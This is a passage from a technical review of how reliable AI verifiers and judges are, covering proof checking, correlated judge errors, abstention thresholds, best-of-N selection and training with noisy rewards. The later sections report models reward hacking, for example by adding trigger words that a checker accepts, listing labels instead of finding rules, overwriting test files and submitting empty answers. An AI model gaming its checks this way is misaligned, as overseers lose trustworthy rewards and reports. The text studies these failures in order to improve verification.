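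Unanimity worked partly because the two versions made different mistakes. The version trained on examples of proofs and critiques accepted eight of the wrong proofs when used alone. The version trained by reinforcement learning rejected six of those eight. The general version of Nemotron would have rejected only two of the eight, and adding its judgements to the panel of 16 would have removed just two more proofs, both correct.

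The system wrongly accepted two proofs. One had lost a single mark for a minor formality. The other, which got zero, assumed that rearranging the columns of a grid would make no difference, and a counterexample showed that its final answer was wrong. Each of the three versions of Nemotron had judged this proof eight times and given it full marks every time. If each judgement had independently had a 50% chance of missing the error, all 24 would have missed it about once in 17 million cases. The judgements clearly shared a weakness, and asking the same models again would probably not have exposed it.

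At the real competition, human graders gave the system 30 points out of 42, one more than it needed for a gold medal. It got full marks on the four problems where the search ended with an accepted proof. On Problems 3 and 6, the search ran until the time limit, and the submitted proofs earned one point each. The system's own verifier and the jury of three models both put the total at about 32, with the whole difference coming from these two problems. Moshkov and colleagues attribute it to a blind spot that the models share. Two proofs are too few to tell how common such blind spots are, but they show that models from different companies can agree and still be wrong.

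### Errors in the labels

Error rates measured against expert labels are more convincing. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had people with doctoral-level training judge 888 AI-written proofs of university problems. The selection favoured proofs on which a smaller model had given inconsistent verdicts, so they were harder to judge than usual. The last column of the table applies the precision formula to the measured error rates.

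| Verifier | False accepts | False rejects | Precision if half the proofs are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 26.7% | 21.1% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.4% | 21.9% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.0% | 6.0% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.1% | 3.6% | 61% |

Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely reject correct proofs, but they accept more than half of incorrect ones. GPT-5.5 is stricter, and nearly all of its false rejections came from treating conventional omissions or harmless notation as serious errors.

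A verdict can also be right for the wrong reason, as DeepSeekMath-V2 points out. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but it rejected only 55.1% of the invalid proofs with an explanation that agreed with the experts' analysis.

Expert labels contain mistakes too. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, re-examined olympiad proofs that human graders had marked as correct and language models had rejected. GPT-5 had found a critical error that the graders missed in 9 of 20 such cases and a minor flaw in another 9. Its other 2 objections were unfounded. For Qwen3-30B, a much smaller model, 18 of 20 objections were unfounded. The measured false reject rate therefore overstated the strong verifier's mistakes much more than the weak one's.

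This review covered only disagreements. If the graders and the verifier both miss an error, the proof counts as correctly accepted, so label errors can also make the false accept rate look too low.

Papers sometimes give the wrong error rate as well. *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes proofs for open research questions. Its verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts confirmed all 17. The paper calls this a false positive rate of 0 out of 17, but the figure describes precision, as does the 2.0% reported for the algebra counterexamples. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, 17 successes support a precision of at least 84%. That bound assumes the 17 cases are independent, but several of the proofs probably answered the same question, since the system solved only five research projects.

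### Stronger generators and harder problems

A verifier's error rates also depend on which model wrote the answers. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 language models solved problems and judged one another's solutions. One verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 32% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, and 83% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B.

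In the examples that Zhou and colleagues examined, weak models tended to contradict themselves, which made their errors easy to spot. A strong model was more likely to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. Problem difficulty alone doesn't explain why strong models' errors are harder to spot, because the comparison used only problems that every model had answered wrongly at least once.

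Verifiers accept correct answers less often on harder problems, probably because many of them solve the problem themselves and compare answers. Their own answers are more often wrong on hard problems, so they reject more correct ones. Difficulty had no consistent effect on how often verifiers rejected wrong answers.

Suppose the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers from both models, and the weak model is right 30% of the time and the strong one 70%. With the false accept rates above, checking raises the accuracy of accepted answers from 30% to about 55% for the weak model, but only from 70% to about 72% for the strong one. The experiment showed a similar pattern on a group of fairly easy mathematics problems, with GPT-4o as the verifier. Checking reduced the gap between a 9-billion-parameter model and a 27-billion-parameter model of the same family from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5.

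All of these models are now old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current models. But a company that replaces its generator with a better one should measure its verifier's errors again, even if the verifier hasn't changed.

### Whether checking is easier than solving

*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers*, a 2026 workshop paper, found that language models are often less accurate at judging solutions than at solving the same tasks, across multiple-choice questions, programming and multi-step problems. Wei's examples of answers that are easy to check, such as a completed Sudoku, might suggest the opposite. The models accepted correct solutions more reliably than they rejected wrong ones, and missed small errors in almost correct solutions. They did better when given explicit criteria.

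A verifier can be less accurate than the solver and still be useful. Suppose a solver gets 90% of problems right, and a verifier accepts 88% of its correct answers and rejects 70% of its wrong ones. The verifier gives the right verdict only 86% of the time, but 96% of the answers it accepts are correct. A verifier that accepted every answer would give the right verdict 90% of the time, but only 90% of the answers it accepted would be correct, the same as with no verifier.

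*When Does Verification Pay Off?* therefore measures verifier gain, which is precision minus the solver's accuracy. In this example, the gain is 6 percentage points. Verifier gain is positive whenever the verifier accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. In tests with 144 solver-verifier pairs, the predicted gain correlated with the actual improvement when the solver kept trying, up to ten times, until the verifier accepted an answer.

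The full study covered 37 models and nine sets of problems. Gains were largest for mathematics and for logic puzzles such as Sudoku. They were smaller for factual questions, because someone who doesn't know the answer to a chemistry question usually can't recognise it either.

Checking also worked better when the solver and verifier came from different model families. The more a solver's answers resembled the verifier's own, the more often the verifier accepted wrong ones. Strong reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers, perhaps because they already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from the Qwen3 models and 73% of those from the DeepSeek models, compared with 1% to 2% for two older families.

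Kong and colleagues compared how well 11 models wrote and judged proofs on 31 doctoral-level problems. Models that wrote better proofs were usually better at rejecting invalid ones (a rank correlation of 0.78) but tended to be worse at accepting valid ones (−0.49).

### Majority votes and single objections

Taking a majority vote over several judgements works badly when errors are hard to find. Suppose a verifier notices a certain error 30% of the time. A majority of nine independent judgements will notice it only about 10% of the time. If a single objection is enough to reject the proof, the chance of catching the error rises to 96%.

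Huang and colleagues call the single-objection rule pessimistic verification. In their tests, majority voting hardly improved on one judgement, while the pessimistic rule kept improving as they added more judgements. But adding judgements also produces more false objections. With nine independent judgements, each with a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a correct proof, the rule would reject 37% of correct proofs.

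The most efficient version of the method checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error. With GPT-5-mini and 1,000 olympiad proofs, false accepts fell from about 34% to 18%, while false rejects rose from 8% to 15%.

Repeated judgements by one model are far from independent. Kong and colleagues trained a verifier that accepted 23.0% of invalid proofs in a single pass. If its passes were independent, eight in a row would all accept an invalid proof less than once in 100,000 cases. In practice, requiring all eight to accept lowered the false accept rate only to 15.0%. The rule was still worth using, because false rejects rose only from 18.6% to 20.6%.

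### Nine judges with two effective votes

We might expect AI judges from different companies to make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as correct.

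Kohli measured the average correlation *φ* between two judges' errors, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. For *k* judges, a standard formula from survey statistics gives the effective number of independent votes as

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*).

The average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Five judges were already equivalent to almost 2, and no number of similar judges could exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

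The panel's majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such pair. Unanimous verdicts were much more accurate than the panel's verdicts overall, but 9.1% of them were still wrong.

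More sophisticated vote-counting methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even when they used the correct labels. On two similar sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. But Kohli identified the best judge from the results, and someone without labels wouldn't know which judge to choose.

Some of the correlation may be specific to this task. The selection deliberately included sentences that people disagree about, so a shared "error" can mean that the models all took a reasonable minority view. But the panel was also worth only about two independent votes on a different task, choosing the better of two responses.

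### Weighting verifiers without labels

*Weaver* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and Chen) reports better results from combining more than 30 weak verifiers. On a set of very hard science questions, individual verifiers were right 43% to 62% of the time. When at least 20 of them agreed, they were right 91% of the time, compared with 48% when they were evenly split.

Weaver first turns every verifier's score into a yes or no, using correct labels for 1% of the data to set the cut-offs. It drops verifiers whose outputs are yes too often or no too often to be informative. It then estimates how reliable the rest are from how often they agree with one another, and gives more weight to the reliable ones.

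A simplified example shows how agreement can reveal accuracy without labels. Suppose three verifiers make independent errors, and each is equally accurate on correct and wrong answers. Let *a* be twice a verifier's accuracy minus 1, so that guessing gives 0 and perfection gives 1. Twice the rate at which two verifiers agree, minus 1, then equals the product of their two *a* values. If A and B agree on 74% of answers, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%, the three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. It follows that

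*a*² for verifier A = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64,

so *a* is 0.8 and A is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 70% for C.

The method depends on the verifiers' errors being independent once the correctness of the answer is known. Suppose A is still right 90% of the time, but B and C are copies of a single model that is right 70% of the time. The copies always agree with each other, and each agrees with A on 66% of answers. The calculation would rate both copies as perfect and A as only 66% accurate, so Weaver would give the most weight to the two less accurate verifiers.

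Despite this risk, Weaver did well in practice. An older Llama model wrote 100 answers to each science question. At least one answer was right for 82.8% of the questions, but the most common answer was right for only 45.5%. The answer Weaver chose was right for 72.1%. Saad-Falcon and colleagues then trained a small model to predict Weaver's scores. The small model kept up to 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy and needed less than a thousandth of the computation.

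Weighting probably helped more here than in Kohli's tests because Weaver's verifiers varied more in type and quality. Kohli's nine judges had similar error rates, between 28% and 36%, so there was little to gain from trusting some more than others.

### Abstaining when confidence is low

A verifier can leave doubtful cases to a person or a better model. The share of cases it decides is its coverage, and the share of those decisions that are wrong is its selective risk. Suppose four verdicts, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong and right. Deciding only the first two cases gives a risk of 0%, deciding three gives 33%, and deciding all four gives 25%.

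For deciding when to abstain, the order of the confidence scores matters more than their values. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that confidence can match the true success rate without separating right from wrong. If a verifier is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence in every case, its confidence is accurate but useless for this decision. If it reports 51% whenever it is right and 50% whenever it is wrong, the values are badly off, but a threshold between them removes every error.

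*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes how to choose a threshold with a statistical guarantee. The judge compares two responses and should agree with the majority of human annotators. The user chooses the largest acceptable rate of disagreement, *α*, and the acceptable probability, *δ*, that the guarantee fails. The method also needs comparisons that people have already labelled.

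The procedure starts with a high confidence threshold and counts how often the judge disagrees with people when the judge's confidence is above that threshold. From this count, it calculates an upper bound on the true rate of disagreement, which holds with probability 1 − *δ*. It lowers the threshold step by step until the bound exceeds *α*, then keeps the previous threshold. Here is an invented example with *α* and *δ* both at 10%.

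| Confidence threshold | Cases decided | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 5 | 5.0% | 9.1% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 13 | 6.5% | 9.3% |
| 0.85 | 300 | 27 | 9.0% | 11.5% |

The method would set the threshold at 0.90. At 0.85, the observed rate is still below 10%, but the true rate could easily be above it. A small set of labels limits what the method can certify, because even with no disagreements, it takes at least 22 cases above the threshold to bring the bound below 10%.

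If a cheap judge's confidence falls below its threshold, the case goes to a stronger judge with its own threshold. If no judge is confident enough, the system abstains. To measure confidence, Jung and colleagues gave the judge examples of several people's preferences, had it imitate each person, and checked how far the imitations agreed. For GPT-4, this roughly halved the gap between stated confidence and agreement with people.

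The method was tested on summaries of online posts, with a target of 90% agreement and *δ* set to 10%. The test was repeated on 1,000 random splits of the data.

| Method | Share of cases decided | Runs that reached 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, when its stated confidence is at least 90% | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4, threshold set from the observed rate | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Three judges, thresholds set from the upper bound | 55.7% | 90.8% |

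Setting the threshold from the upper bound instead of the observed rate reduced coverage only slightly and nearly doubled the share of runs that met the target. In a test on chatbot conversations with a target of 80%, the system decided 79.1% of cases, and its two cheaper judges handled 88.1% of those.

The guarantee holds only if the labelled cases come from the same source as the cases the judge will decide later. The method also relies on disagreement tending to rise as the threshold falls. If the judge's most confident verdicts are often wrong, the method stops early and leaves nearly every case undecided. Like AlphaGo Zero's limit on wrongful resignations, the bound is only an average, so errors could cluster in one unusual kind of case. The method also guarantees agreement only with the majority of annotators, who may be wrong. Certifying proofs this way would require labels from experts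 who had checked each proof carefully.

Drawing cases from the same source also means keeping the same base rate. A threshold set on a sample where half the proofs are correct could give a precision of 94%, as Nemotron's unanimous rule would in the earlier calculation. If the system then moves to research problems where only 1% of proofs are correct, precision falls to 15%, even if the verifier recognises correct and wrong proofs just as well as before.

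## What happens when outputs are selected or trained to pass

A verifier's measured error rates can mislead once people keep only the answers that pass, or use its verdicts as rewards to train a model. Selection changes which answers reach the user, and training changes which answers the model writes.

### Drawing answers until one passes

Many systems let a model attempt the same problem repeatedly and return the first answer that a verifier accepts. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 1% of its attempts, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, the verifier would accept 90 of the 100 correct answers and 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so only 90 of the 585 accepted answers, or about 15%, would be correct.

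Further attempts don't raise this share, because the 300th attempt has the same chance of being correct as the first. They only make it more likely that the system returns something. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses this process using *a*, the probability that an attempt is both correct and accepted (here 0.009), and *s*, the probability that it is accepted at all (0.0585). After *N* attempts, the system has returned a correct answer with probability

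(*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*).

| Attempts allowed | At least one attempt is correct | System returns a correct answer | System returns a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.9% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.0% | 38.3% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 15.3% | 84.4% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 15.4% | 84.6% |

With few attempts, the system does nearly as well as it would with a perfect verifier, but as attempts increase it reaches a ceiling of *a*/*s*. A single attempt usually produces no answer, so the user at least knows the problem is unsolved. After 100 attempts, the user nearly always gets an answer, but it is usually wrong.

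Repeated sampling also increases the share of accepted answers that come from hard problems. Suppose half of a set of problems are as hard as this one, and the model solves the other half in 50% of its attempts. With one attempt per problem, 86% of accepted answers are correct. If the system keeps trying until it has an accepted answer to every problem, that falls to 55%, even though the verifier's false accept rate is 5% in both cases. The share falls because every hard problem now contributes an accepted answer.

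A stricter verifier raises the highest precision that selection can reach. In the 1% example, precision reaches 90% if the false accept rate falls to 0.1%. *T1* (2025) proves for a simple case, where right and wrong answers are equally likely, that rejecting more wrong answers always improves selection among two or more attempts. But the strictness required can far exceed that of ordinary tests. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) experiments with verifiers that reject about a quarter, a half or three quarters of wrong programs. On a problem with a 1% solve rate, even the strictest of these would give about 4% precision if it accepted every correct program.

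### Choosing the highest score

Some systems make a fixed number of attempts and return the one with the highest score. With 1,000 attempts, this works like a very strict threshold, so the result depends on which answers the verifier scores in the top 0.1%.

Suppose two verifiers each accept 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones at their usual thresholds. If we raise each threshold until only 0.1% of wrong answers pass, the first verifier still accepts 40% of correct answers, but the second accepts only 1% because it gives a few wrong answers its highest scores. When 1% of the answers being checked are correct, the stricter threshold raises the first verifier's precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) from 15% to 80% and lowers the second's from 15% to 9%.

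A verifier's ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the share of correct answers it accepts against the share of wrong answers it accepts, at every threshold. According to *Checking the Checkers*, *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the part of this curve near zero false accepts limits the accuracy that more sampling can reach, and that experiments with little sampling can't predict the limit. By the rule of three, confirming a false accept rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 wrong answers with no false accepts. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) combines the curve with the model's coverage, since a verifier can't select a correct answer that the model never writes.

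Researchers saw a related problem earlier with learned reward models, which score quality instead of giving a verdict. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that if a system optimises such a score for long enough, real quality eventually falls even as the score improves.

An imperfect verifier can still be much better than none. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) compares training a model to imitate *n* correct solutions with training it on *n* verdicts about its own attempts. For answers of up to *H* tokens, the paper proves that imitation can fall short of the best result by an amount proportional to *H*/√*n*, while a simple method using verdicts falls short by at most about *H*/*n*. If *n* grows in proportion to *H*, the advantage of verdicts therefore grows with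 √*H*. The proof requires the model's correct solutions to vary, for example in length, and the model to have a reasonable chance of beating its own average. It also assumes that verdicts measure correctness, so it doesn't cover a model that learns to get wrong answers accepted.

### The signal that training receives

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to each question and a verifier gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

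With *f* and *r* again as the false accept and false reject rates, a correct answer earns 1 − *r* on average, and a wrong one earns *f*. Subtracting the group's average reward from both leaves the difference between them unchanged:

*J* = (1 − *r*) − *f* = 1 − *f* − *r*.

*J*, or Youden's index, measures how strongly the rewards favour correct answers. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong answers at the same rate. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive the same factor in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. Their rule-based checker had a much higher *J* on the MATH-500 problems than the judge mentioned earlier, according to the error rates in *Checking the Checkers*.

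| Verifier | False accepts | False rejects | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language-model judge | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how *J* affects a common training method called GRPO, which also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ. If *p* is the share of a model's answers to a question that are wrong, and η is the learning rate, then

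d*p*/d*t* = −η × (*J*/σ) × *p*²(1 − *p*)².

Everything on the right except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* determines the direction. Training eliminates wrong answers when *J* is positive and makes them dominant when *J* is negative. When *J* is zero, training has no consistent direction. Rad and colleagues checked this by using deliberately corrupted rewards to train a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs. Its accuracy on new problems rose when *J* was positive and fell when it was negative.

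The size of *J* affects how fast the model learns. On a question the model gets right half the time, the equation gives learning about 1.8 times as fast with the rule-based checker as with the judge. In theory, both would reach the same accuracy after unlimited training. Real training stops much sooner, and it often includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which makes the final accuracy depend on *J* too. *Checking the Checkers* reports that with *J* at 0.3, the programming model reached 16.0% when most errors were false rejects and 14.6% when most were false accepts, compared with 20.8% without checker errors. If the model never gets a question right, *p* stays at 1 because there is no correct answer to reward.

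In practice, training with a positive *J* hasn't always improved the model. When Cai and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on a judge's verdicts alone, its average score on six mathematics benchmarks fell from 12.6% to 8.7%, while training with a rule-based checker raised it to 15.9%. If the judge's *J* was near 0.50 in that run, the model should have improved, though more slowly. A likely explanation is that the analysis assumes every wrong answer is equally likely to pass, whereas a real judge may consistently accept certain kinds of wrong answer, which the model can learn to write.

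### Errors a model can learn to trigger

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random errors with consistent ones by adding each kind to a perfect checker. The task was arithmetic with three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. In each of 500 training steps, the model answered 64 questions four times each. The table shows accuracy on 500 new questions.

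| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers with a certain formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
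| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors did limited damage even at a rate of 50%. The consistent false rejects were also fairly harmless, because the model learned to avoid the formatting mark and then improved as usual. The last three rows show exploitable errors, which are false accepts that a model can learn to trigger during training.

The "python" checker never rejected a correct answer, so its *J* never fell below zero, yet the model unlearned the task. Qwen3-1.7B initially got about one question in five right, so an ordinary attempt received an average reward of about 0.2, while an answer containing "python" always received 1. The model began writing what looked like a Python program followed by an invented result, such as −33.054 for the sum above, which is 79.637, instead of just adding the word to its usual working. When the checker accepted "Certainly",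 the model put that word at the front of a mostly sound calculation. Once nearly every answer began that way and received 1, the rewards no longer favoured correct answers.

To predict which triggers cause collapse, Egashira and colleagues calculated a "conditional advantage". This measures whether the perfect checker tends to score answers containing a phrase higher or lower than the model's other answers to the same question. They then trained OLMo3-7B about 60 times, using a different three-word phrase as the trigger each time. Four of the runs show the pattern.

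| Trigger phrase | Share of answers containing it at first | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases associated with good working became more common and stopped progress early. Phrases associated with bad working either disappeared or took over, depending on how common they were at the start. In the last run, the model ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. The two phrases associated with bad working differed in frequency by only a factor of about two, and each was tested in a single run, so the boundary between disappearing and taking over is uncertain.

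Training against the verifier with the lower average error rate can produce a worse model. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses a checker accepted by allowing errors on only one side of the right number. The checker made fewer false accepts at the start, but the trained models did worse, apparently because the rewards now pushed them to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

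A model can't exploit an error it never encounters. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" in this task, so the trigger did not harm it. The base models also ignored the "python" trigger when it worked only half the time.

Even a checker that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo filled its answers with repeated English words that caused errors in the language detector.

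### Hacking verifiers that nobody modified

A model is reward hacking when it earns high rewards without doing the intended task. *Checking the Checkers* describes an example from *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff and colleagues, 2026), where models had to find a general rule that explains a set of labelled examples. The checker tested only whether an answer gave the right labels. Some models learned to list each example's label instead of finding a rule, in one case on up to 74% of the hard tasks. The checker's reward and the true reward began to diverge after about 250 training steps. The gap stayed close to zero with a checker that also required the answer to work on an equivalent version of the task, where listing the labels would fail.

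Judges have failed in training too. In one experiment, five of ten training runs against a yes-or-no judge collapsed, mostly because the model had started submitting empty answers. People can also attack judges deliberately, and larger judges are not reliably safer.

A verifier that is more accurate before training doesn't necessarily provide a better reward. Egashira and colleagues cite tests of mathematics verifiers by Huang, Zeng and colleagues, in which language-model verifiers were more accurate than rule-based ones on a fixed set of answers. But they were also easier to hack, and the models trained on their verdicts ended up worse.

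If a model can change the files that test its code, it may learn to overwrite the tests. *Checking the Checkers* reports that in one such experiment a small model, Phi-4-mini, overwrote the tests in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems. Models can also learn to hack from examples. When six models were first trained on a set of solutions in which just 1.2% contained hacking, two of them began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

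Some real false accepts have done little harm. The incomplete tests in MBPP, the set of Python problems, raised a model's rewards during training without changing its accuracy on other problems, and the number of false accepts did not grow over 800 steps. The incorrect programs passed because of gaps in particular tests, and the model apparently found no general way to exploit those gaps.

### "Good enough" and "destructive"

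*An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) and *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) appear to reach opposite conclusions about how much verifier error training can tolerate. *Checking the Checkers* argues that the first two studied different kinds of error.

When Plesner and colleagues trained models to program and reversed all the rewards for up to 15% of the groups of answers, chosen at random, the best result stayed within 2 points of the result without errors. In mathematics, Zhu and Kang replaced correct entries in the answer key with wrong answers that the model tended to give. Performance fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the entries were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

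Calculating *J* for a single question shows the difference. Suppose the right answer is 15, the key says 12, and 60% of the model's wrong attempts give 12. The checker rejects every correct answer and accepts 60% of the wrong ones, so *J* is 1 − 0.6 − 1, or −0.6. If the key instead gave a random number such as 8,413, the model would almost never match it, *J* would be about zero, and the model would learn nothing from the question. Errors in the key that match the model's mistakes can therefore train it toward wrong answers on some questions even while the average *J* remains positive.

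This explains much of the disagreement but not all of it. Egashira and colleagues report that training on only such labels still improved the model, though by less, when by this calculation it should have made the model worse. Some of the supposedly wrong labels were correct, which may have helped. But when the model could make several attempts at each question, it did worse than before training.

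Random errors can also cause sizable losses. When Plesner and colleagues reversed 10% of individual rewards instead of whole groups, performance fell by 3.0 to 4.7 points. That was more than Zhu and Kang's models lost with 10% of the key wrong, though the two tasks aren't directly comparable. One possible reason is that reversing every reward in a group of correct answers leaves the rewards equal, while reversing only one creates a false contrast. The effect also depends on the model. In another study, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on MATH-500 when rewards were reversed for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without errors, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%.

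Results with Qwen models need particular caution. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, for which *J* is zero, and 29.1 points from correct ones. Other model families gained little from random rewards or got worse. The Qwen model may have seen the benchmark before, since it could complete 54.6% of the problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen.

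### Repairing tests and answer keys

The most direct remedy is to remove the errors before training, which for programming tasks means finding wrong programs that pass and adding tests that reject them. In *Checking the Checkers*, an audit using 16 sample programs per task predicted which tests would reward wrong code during training. Repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the false accepts. In another project, an automated procedure fixed 9 of 11 hackable programming tasks for $3.60.

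Repairs can also protect the testing environment. Tightening it for AI agents that use software tools cut the share of exploited tasks from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing the number of tasks completed. However, most of that evidence comes from tests of finished models, not from training. For wrong answer keys of the kind Zhu and Kang studied, only rechecking the labels worked.

An audit finds only the kinds of faults it was designed to detect. New tests can also reject correct programs, as the replacement tests that language models wrote for SWE-bench Verified often did.

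### Giving rejected answers a second check

Having a language model recheck the answers that a rule-based checker rejects makes scoring more accurate and can also improve training. In one review of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct. *Checking the Checkers* reports that TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter model built for this job, raised the trained models' scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and added 6% to the time per training step.

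Cai and colleagues got lower average scores on six mathematics benchmarks when they used TinyV to recheck a small sample of rejections.

| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | With second check | With second check and correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6% | 15.9% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
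| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

On its own, the second check lowered the average for three of the four models. It may have overturned some correct verdicts, since a verifier that recovers correct answers can also accept wrong ones.

The last column adds a correction for the false rejects that remain. Suppose the rule-based checker accepts 800 answers, and TinyV rechecks a random tenth of the rejected ones and overturns 20 verdicts. That suggests about 200 false rejects among 1,000 correct answers, so *r* is 20%. Training then gives each accepted answer a weight of *r*, or 0.2, and each rejected answer a weight of *r* − 1, or −0.8. A correct answer gets 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 on average, so false rejects no longer push the model away from correct answers. A wrong answer gets −*J* on average, which makes it less likely.

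The correction also helped when false rejects depended on the answer's format. A model trained without it fell from 20.3% to 17.6%, while one trained with it rose to 31.9%. But the correction assumes that false accepts don't depend on what the model writes, and nobody has tested it against an error that the model can exploit. According to *Checking the Checkers*, the correction failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong labels even when given the true error rates.

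### Using a trusted check some of the time

Getting a trusted verdict may be practical for some answers but not for all. Egashira and colleagues switched between the faulty checker and the perfect one during training. For errors that had stopped progress early, using the perfect checker in one step out of ten was enough to keep the model improving, though more slowly. Preventing the collapse caused by "python" required the perfect checker in every second step.

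In most cases, the model kept producing the trigger alongside correct working. The faulty checker then gave every answer a score of 1, so the model learned nothing from the steps that used it and learned instead from the trusted steps. A company that later relied on the faulty checker alone would still have a false accept rate near 100%.

Trusted checks also help when there is no answer key and a model learns from its own majority answer instead. *Checking the Checkers* describes a run in which the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising. In another study, adding correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose those problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.

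### Auditing the model's current outputs

Because training changes what a model writes, developers need to remeasure the verifier's errors during training. *Checking the Checkers* recommends reporting both error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training, and tracking a trusted score alongside the reward. A small audit can catch a serious problem. If 60 randomly chosen accepted answers are all correct, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the accepted answers at that stage are wrong.

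In one audit of a model trained against a process verifier, rephrasing the model's answers without changing their content removed 43% of the gain in reward. That part of the gain had come from wording that scored higher with the verifier. Audits can also help repair a verifier. When researchers retrained a judge on phrases it had wrongly accepted, the average number of false accepts in a training run fell from 655 to 42, and none of the runs collapsed. After this one round of retraining, a fresh search still found phrases that fooled the retrained judges 8.75% to 31% of the time.

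*The Verification Horizon* applies the same idea to AI agents that write software. It argues that every practical verifier is a proxy for what people want, and that training widens the gap between the two. Its experiments use tests to verify general programming, written criteria for web interfaces, users' reactions for everyday tasks, and an AI agent for long projects. The paper reports that task-specific verifiers suppressed reward hacking and improved the finished work. It concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as a model improves, so developers have to keep updating the verifier.

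The conclusion is reasonable for software, where requirements are rarely complete, but it does not extend to claims that have a sound certificate, such as the claim that a number is the greatest common divisor of two others.

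## Judging open-ended work

Medical advice, essays and research papers usually have no certificate or answer key. They also have no end state, such as checkmate, that settles whether they succeeded. A person or a language model can still judge them, but someone first has to decide what counts as a good result.

### Three ways for a verdict to go wrong

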